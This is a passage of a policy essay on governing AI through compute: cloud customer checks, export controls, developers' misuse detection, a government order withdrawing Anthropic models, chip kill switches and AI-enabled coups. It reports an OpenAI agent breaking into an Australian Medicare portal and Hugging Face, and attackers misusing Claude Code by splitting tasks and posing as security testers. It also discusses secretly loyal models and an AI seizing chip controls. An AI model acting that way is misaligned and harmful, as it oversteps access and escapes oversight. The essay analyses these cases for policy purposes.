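The remaining use is enforcement. Refusing to sell or rent chips to someone is the simplest form, and export controls already do this. The paper also describes chips with physical limits on how many can work together, chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run before it can start. These would take longer because some still need basic research. A remote switch would also have to be extremely secure, because an intruder who controlled it could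 disable the chips of everyone who relied on them.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. That protects the privacy of ordinary users and keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but some dangerous work could go unseen. They say other policies are needed for specialized military or biological models, which may need little computing.

### The provider as inspector

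Governments have few staff who could inspect data centers, so some researchers would give part of the job to cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed borrowing the know-your-customer rule from banking. Cloud providers would check the identity of customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim argued that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because a provider can suspend an account at any time but a seller can't easily get a chip back.

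*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs for the cloud provider. The provider would secure the models on its machines, keep records of how much computing customers use, verify who the customers are and some of what they are doing, and restrict those who break the rules. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and refuse to let some people board.

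The record-keeping needs little new technology. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 H100s for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might run at 40% of that speed.

25,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 10.4 million ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The provider can use the bill to work out roughly how many operations a training run used. For a run of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the provider doesn't know whether the developer achieved 30% or 50% of the chips' full speed, its estimate will range from about 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is close enough for most regulation. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its general threshold for reporting a training run.

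A provider can probably also tell training from inference. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly and run at a steady load for weeks are likely to be training a model, while chips that work in small groups and are busiest during office hours are more likely to be answering users. A tenant could try to disguise one workload as the other, and Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem.

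Without looking at a tenant's code and data, providers can't currently learn finer details, such as what kind of data a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let a tenant prove such things without showing its data, but the attacks on attestation described earlier would have to be stopped first.

Checking only the largest customers keeps the cost down. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in the example would cost about $144 million, and few customers spend that much. The insurer would stay far below the threshold. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that run data centers for their own use, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by buying a cloud company. But then the data center and the developer it checks would have the same owner, so a regulator would need its own access to the records,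 and perhaps to the building.

### The unfinished customer-identification rule

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used the providers' machines for large AI training runs. The rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

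The rule targeted hackers as well as AI. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that the rule put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, explained that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers so that their traffic appears to come from inside the United States, where the National Security Agency isn't allowed to monitor networks.

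Cloud companies strongly opposed the proposal, telling the government that the checks would be very expensive and that skilled attackers would get past them with fake identities. The second objection is partly right, because an intelligence agency can set up a convincing company and a criminal can use someone else's passport. But it is harder to use a false identity while spending $144 million than while renting one server for a week. Identity checks are therefore likely to work better for large training runs than for hacking.

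The proposal seems to have stalled. A database of AI policies still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as not finalized in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed part of the rule's legal basis. The other part was an order on foreign hackers that Trump had signed at the end of his first term, which didn't depend on Biden's.

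Even the full rule would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to add American customers above a high threshold, because American developers can also build dangerous models.

### Renting chips the law won't let you buy

US export controls have stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips for several years, but they did not stop them from renting the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

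The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would change this by extending export controls to remote access. It passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, also lists it as in committee.

Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. Cloud providers could choose whether to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Providers would have a financial reason not to report their best customers.

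The administration has acted without waiting for Congress. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely.

A broader rule took effect on November 19. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies need a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will provide a lot of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centers must check who their customers are and who owns them. If a data center starts serving such companies later, its operator or owner may need a license then. In its announcement, Bureau of Industry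 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI in such documents.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data center or a linked group. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. This is low, because 760 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

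The rule makes an exception for systems that recommend products in online stores or posts on social media. The exception will be hard to police. A provider may be able to tell that a tenant is training something, but it can't easily distinguish a recommendation system from a language model without looking at the tenant's work. Otherwise, it may have to take the tenant's word.

The threshold applies to each data center or linked group, so a company that rents smaller amounts from several unrelated operators might not exceed it at any of them. The rule regulates exports to foreign data centers, so it appears to leave out a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The unfinished customer-identification rule would have covered some of those rentals.

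Nobody can yet judge how well the November rule works, because data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule does show that the US government currently finds it worth checking who a customer is and where its parent company has its headquarters. A license can depend on those facts without anyone having tested whether the model is safe.

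### What AI companies have caught

The best evidence that central monitoring works comes from model developers, who can read what their users ask. They typically run automatic filters over requests and answers, look for accounts that share payment details or patterns of use, and have investigators examine suspicious accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse they find. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. That October, OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules. Some belonged to scammers, and others spread propaganda or helped with hacking.

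Anthropic reported a more sophisticated case in November 2025. A group that it believes worked for the Chinese government had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations around the world. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a few important decisions. The group divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. By then, the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

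This case shows the advantage of having many requests pass through one company. No single request revealed the campaign, but Anthropic could see the pattern across accounts and days. If the group had run an equally capable model on its own machines, only the 30 targets would have had a chance to notice, and each would have seen only its own part of the campaign. The access that made detection possible also lets the company read innocent people's conversations, which is the conflict with sealed servers described earlier.

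In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy customer. Anthropic eventually connected the accounts, but only after thousands had been opened. This supports the cloud industry's warning about fake identities, at least for accounts that cost little to open.

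In all these reports, the companies describe their own success. They choose which cases to publish, and they can't count the ones they missed. Anthropic has also argued for years that the United States should restrict chip sales to China, and its accusation against the three companies helps that argument. The cases are probably real, since victims and police could contradict a company that invented them. But we can't tell from 17 organizations, 30 targets and 40 networks whether monitoring catches most serious misuse or a small part of it.

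Rare misuse is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to criminals, and a filter flags 90% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to a criminal. If the company bans all the flagged accounts automatically, most of the people it bans will be innocent. Investigators can review the flagged accounts first, but a ransomware attack may take only hours, and the review may take longer.

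### The Medicare portal

A company can also have the records and not check them, or check them and not tell anyone. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model made the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a password. It reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch and on OpenAI's own account.

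*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The harm therefore seems to have been small, but OpenAI did not notify Services Australia until months after the access.

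| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The model gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing old training and test activity |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency reads the email |
| September 15 | The agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

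OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach, and it was looking only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It then took almost four more weeks to tell the Australians. The company later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was unhappy with how long the disclosure took. The agency was also slow, taking 12 days to contact OpenAI, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages revealed further delays in Canberra.

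Still, OpenAI could reconstruct the intrusion two months later because the model had run on machines where the company kept records. Services Australia doesn't seem to have noticed it. If a hobbyist's agent had done the same thing from a laptop, the Australians might never have found out. Central compute made the intrusion visible, but only to OpenAI, which decided when Australia would learn about it.

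A legal deadline would have shortened part of the delay. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after they become aware of it. Under a similar deadline, Australia would have known in August. That would still have been two months late, because a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't require a company to look for incidents. The law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents promptly during training and testing.

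The definition of a reportable incident matters as well. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and events that point to a much higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent quietly entering a foreign government's statistics website probably wouldn't qualify. A broader definition would produce more reports for staff to review. A law should also specify where warnings must be sent, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked only once a day.

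### Models that nobody can switch off

People can run an open-weight model without an account with its developer, and the developer has no more control over downloaded copies than it would have over stolen ones. The table shows how control changes when the insurer, or a criminal, switches from Claude to a model they run themselves.

| Arrangement | Who is placed to notice misuse | Who can stop it |
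|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API | Anthropic, from the requests | Anthropic |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud provider, from the amount and pattern of use | The cloud provider |
| Open-weight model on the user's own servers | The owner | The owner, or police who find the servers |
| Small open-weight model on a laptop | The user | The user, or police who find the laptop |

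Outsiders can still notice the results in every row, as when a company's security team sees an attack arrive.

Attackers have begun to take advantage of this. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

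Requests made through resold access still go through the developer's machines, so its filters can catch them even if the name on the account is false. Tougher identity checks and limits on how many people use one account could make reselling harder. If an attacker runs an open model on their own hardware, AI companies' checks have no effect. The victim's own defenses then matter most, which is why the agency's remark about good security is useful.

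Cloud providers keep some control over open models because the larger ones need a lot of hardware. A criminal can run one small model at home, but will probably have to rent or hijack chips to run thousands of agents at once.

That control disappears when the user owns the chips. The companies with the most private computing are easy to find because they are well known and their data centers are huge. Owners of a few hundred chips are much harder to track without a registry, and chips smuggled into China are harder still to track. Developers may also become able to train large models across many scattered sites, which would make a training run harder to recognize from any single site.

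### How long does a threshold last?

The amount of computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the models that have that ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model as good as last year's best. The performance effect is that the companies with the most chips can use the same improvements to build something better still. The leaders therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and others get it later.

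Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. Biden's order set its threshold in October 2023, 38 months ago. If that rate has held, a model that would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations then would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> now. The developer in the earlier example could train it in the same 120 days with about 930 H100s instead of 25,000. That is just above the threshold in the November export rule, so such a run could fall below it by next summer.

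Regulators can lower a threshold, but each reduction covers more companies with harmless projects. A low enough threshold would cover universities and ordinary businesses, and regulators would lose the advantage of watching only a few customers.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming GPU under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. The estimate relies on benchmarks, where small models often do better than in real work, so the true lag may be longer. In November, for example, Willison ran Qwen 3.8 on a laptop, which no provider controls.

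Monitoring the largest data centers is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a permanent barrier. If a leading developer finds that its new model can discover serious software flaws, other people will probably have a similar model within a year or two, some of them on their own machines. Software makers could use that time to find and fix the flaws, but only if the developer tells them what its model can do. In most countries, disclosing this is still largely the developer's choice.

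## Who could misuse central control?

Governments and technology companies could misuse central control of AI compute, and so could anyone who took it over. Governments and companies have already used it to cut customers off, sometimes for defensible reasons but usually with little outside review. No one is known to have seized political power with AI, though some researchers think central control will make that easier as AI improves.

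### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

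The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities.

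Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others can check its claim because it named the models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

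Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Kahn also reports a simpler explanation from others, who said the government had believed Anthropic's description of Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The public evidence isn't enough to determine which motive mattered more.

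Amazon's role is also awkward because it invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells access to Claude, and a report by Amazon's researchers led the government to shut down Anthropic's best product. Amazon may simply have reported a flaw responsibly, but few developers would want a supplier to have that much influence over them.

### Was using the model an export?

Commerce relied on export control law, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular transaction now needs a license. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

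US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If using Claude counts, giving access to an insurance clerk in Ohio on a work visa could be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't count, because the rule requires a "release" of the technology. The clerk receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

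The rule on exports inside the United States excludes finished code, even though people can, with difficulty, work out a program's design from it. This weakens one argument Commerce could make, that foreign developers can train their own models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing. The letter's legal basis was also odd, because Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied the restriction to Britons and Canadians.

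Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory more plausible, at least for some purposes. The weights are clearly technology, so Commerce could restrict which of Anthropic's foreign employees handle them. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might also count as technology. Neither argument easily justifies blocking a clerk from using the model to summarize a medical claim.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left a judge little time to rule on the case.

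### Who lost access

The order affected people well beyond those the government might have feared, including some who worked for the US government. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. The EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) noted that European officials had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic.

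Losing Mythos may have slowed the people who find and fix software flaws. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the United States hurts its own security if its allies' banks and power grids can't use the best defensive tools, since attackers can enter American systems through a weaker ally.

Most ordinary customers had a fallback because Anthropic's other models kept working. For example, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the software company Cosmic, described how automated work could move to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. An insurer using AI to summarize claims could probably have switched with little harm, since that work rarely needs the newest model. It would have been worse off if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

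On June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press. Fable stayed blocked until the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

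In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the company promised in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### Control and dependence

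People who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous AI system can take some comfort from the June order. With one letter, the government got a model removed within hours, though Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The government could not have done this if Anthropic had published the weights.

For the same reason, the order alarmed governments that rely on American AI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about a "kill switch". The legal scholar Christakis disagreed, because Anthropic had cut off Americans as well and the stated concern was a security flaw. He is probably right that Europe wasn't the target, but a European hospital could still lose its service because of a decision in which it had no say.

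The order also changed how other companies behaved. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The administration permitted a wide release in July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carried a CNBC story, reported that the administration had begun deciding which organizations get early access. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

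In an executive order of June 2, the administration had promised that government testing would be voluntary and that there would be no licensing. It completed its testing framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. A company that knows what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to decline testing.

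Conner, who works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, has described how a president could abuse such a system. The government could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. It could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos for good reasons. Secrecy makes such abuses worrying even without evidence of any, because in each case the public would see only that a model was late or missing.

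### When a company makes the decision

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues observed that computing providers didn't seem to be using their power for political or ideological ends, but might later. Two cases involving Microsoft in 2025 show how hard it can be to distinguish politics from ordinary compliance.

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never suspended its services to the court. But a Microsoft spokesperson referred to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said the company had been in contact with the court throughout.

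Both statements can be true if the court kept its service and Khan lost his account. It is unclear who disconnected him. The answer may matter little to the next official who faces sanctions, because American companies risk penalties for serving a sanctioned person. The German newspaper Handelsblatt later reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product.

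Microsoft made the other decision itself. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls made by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and turned off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

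In both cases customers depended on an American company's judgment, and neither case went through a public hearing. Many people who object to Washington's power over the court's email would nevertheless welcome Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200. Microsoft discovered little on its own. In May it reported finding no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and its later review relied on business records because it did not look at the customer's data.

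The cutoff may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said the unit had quickly moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. When several providers compete, a customer that one company refuses on moral grounds may just move to another. The same competition can help a dissident group that one provider drops.

### Switches inside the chips

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that held its weights. It would not have affected an insurer running an open-weight model on its own server. Some proposals would extend central control to such servers by building checks into their chips.

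The mildest form of control is a location check. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not appear to be near Singapore. Slow networks make the distance estimate rough, and the check fails if someone copies the chip's signing key and uses it to answer from elsewhere. Researchers have copied such keys from Intel processors.

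Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger design in which part of the chip holds a digital license that a regulator must renew. Without a valid license, the chip slows down or stops. They consider the idea speculative and possibly justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. An attacker, or an AI system acting against its developers, might take control of the mechanism. Blocking the renewals would be a simpler attack. If chips stop whenever a license expires, a failure at the licensing office could shut them down everywhere. Letting chips run without a license would avoid this but give smugglers an easy way around the rule.

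Nvidia strongly opposes remote shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that hidden access and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that let officials decrypt calls and turned out to have security flaws. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained such features, so the company also had sales in China to protect.

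His objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law and have officials study further measures, but it would not itself require a remote shutdown. Congress did not pass it in 2025. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate their chips, and said the software couldn't disable them.

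Keeping records carries a risk even when they can't be used to switch anything off. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring creates stores of information that attract thieves. A spy could use a chip registry to find the most valuable computing, and model developers hold even more sensitive records. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it required Fable customers' data to be retained for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards. Retention improves security against misuse, but it may also give an intruder, or a government with a court order, access to a month of confidential work.

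Companies may also shape the controls to their own advantage, which is called regulatory capture. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies know the subject best, and a shared scale could prevent another arbitrary order. But they would also benefit from a standard that their own models pass and a smaller competitor can't afford to meet.

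### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The most serious warning is that a small group could take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators have needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order and workers can strike. If AI systems could do most of their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

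The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty could spread to every agency that used the model. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons much better than anyone who might resist.

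Centralizing compute matters most for the risk that a few people gain exclusive access to powerful AI. A stolen model is of limited use without chips to run it on, but the head of a leading AI project could use hundreds of thousands of chips for a private plan and might be able to deny rivals access to them. A model that runs on laptops could also have secret loyalties, although outside researchers could examine it more easily if its weights were public.

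The argument depends on AI becoming much better at running organizations and controlling physical force. Current models can help an intruder break into a company, but no one has shown that they could replace an army. A plot would also need to stay hidden from engineers, competing companies and foreign intelligence services. These barriers are reasons to doubt that a coup is close, but each would weaken if the same advances let a developer replace its engineers and get far ahead of its competitors. Waiting for a clear attempt before adding safeguards would therefore be unwise.

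This danger matters in deciding whether the United States should combine its leading AI efforts into one national project. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program for AI like the Manhattan Project. A single project would have fewer sites to protect from spies, which fits RAND's advice on securing model weights, and its developers wouldn't need to rush to beat American rivals.

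Hadshar and Davidson argued the following month that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. When there are several developers, each has a reason to expose another's misconduct, and a customer or government agency can turn to a different one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also objected to a national project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warning that rivals such as China might see it as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it.

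Publishing every model's weights would make a monopoly harder to maintain, but it would also give dangerous abilities to far more people. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to attempt a mass killing. If ten million people have it, we should expect about ten to try. An abusive official can lose an election or a court case, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

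US policy doesn't deal consistently with either danger. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the August framework exempts open-weight models from American companies. The government therefore asks to test models that it could withdraw later, but not American open-weight models, which it couldn't withdraw.

Power can be divided without publishing the weights, though. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving several parts of government and several outside groups access to powerful models, so that no official or executive has sole access. A legislature's auditors could look for abuses using the same model as the executive branch, while the weights stayed in a few guarded data centers. For models that could help kill large numbers of people, this seems better than either a monopoly or general release. Wide access to less dangerous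 models, by contrast, gives people a useful alternative if those in central control abuse their power.

### Limits on the controller

Several groups have proposed ways to limit whoever controls advanced AI. Most of the limits were weak or missing in June 2026.

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 | What a stricter rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Anthropic received no detailed reason | Published criteria for a dangerous model |
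| Divided authority | Commerce imposed and lifted the order | Approval by a second body within days |
| Court review | A customer sued 11 days later | A fast hearing with technical experts |
| Public reporting | Bloomberg published the letter after four days | Prompt publication, except for dangerous details |
| Time limit | Commerce decided when to end it | Automatic expiry unless a court or Congress extends it |

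Speed is the best argument for letting an official act alone. If a safeguard failure really let thousands of people attack hospitals, a month of hearings would be too slow. A government could act first and justify the order soon afterward. With a 14-day limit, for example, the June order would have expired four days before Commerce withdrew it, unless officials had persuaded someone else to extend it.

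Even Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law sets a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at such a system. Sastry and colleagues propose protection for whistleblowers and inspectors inside the regulator, who could notice abuses that never reach a court.

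American free speech law offers a model for some safeguards. When officials must approve speech in advance, courts have required quick decisions and prompt review, and have put the burden of proof on the government. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should have similar protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

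Another proposal, described by Sastry and colleagues, divides the technical power itself. Chips would start a risky training run only after several parties had signed it digitally, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would stop a single reckless leader, but if every party must sign, each has a veto. Requiring three signatures out of five would let the work continue if one signer were obstructive or had lost a key, though three could still collude. The signers should also answer to different people, because five officials whom one president can dismiss offer little more protection than one.

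Private companies need limits too, since courts and elections don't directly constrain their decisions about customers. A hospital could ask for a contract that promises notice, a reason and time to move its data before a cutoff, with exceptions for emergencies. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The promise to go to court is useful but limited, because Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost.

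### Computing in more than one country

After the June order, European politicians renewed their calls for European computing and models. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the Commission said the episode showed why Europe needs more technological independence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* urged governments and companies to prioritize control of their digital dependencies.

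Placing an American company's servers in Europe achieves only part of this. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said it had not happened. Local servers also wouldn't have kept Fable running, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

The EU has also planned large data centers of its own. In April 2025 the Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would hold a little over twice as many chips as Colossus 1, one of the sites Anthropic rents. They could serve many hospitals and government offices, but Europe would need much more to compete with the leading American developers. It would also probably have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia, so the US government could restrict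 the supply of new ones. Switching off chips already in European buildings would be harder, unless those chips needed a license from abroad to keep running.

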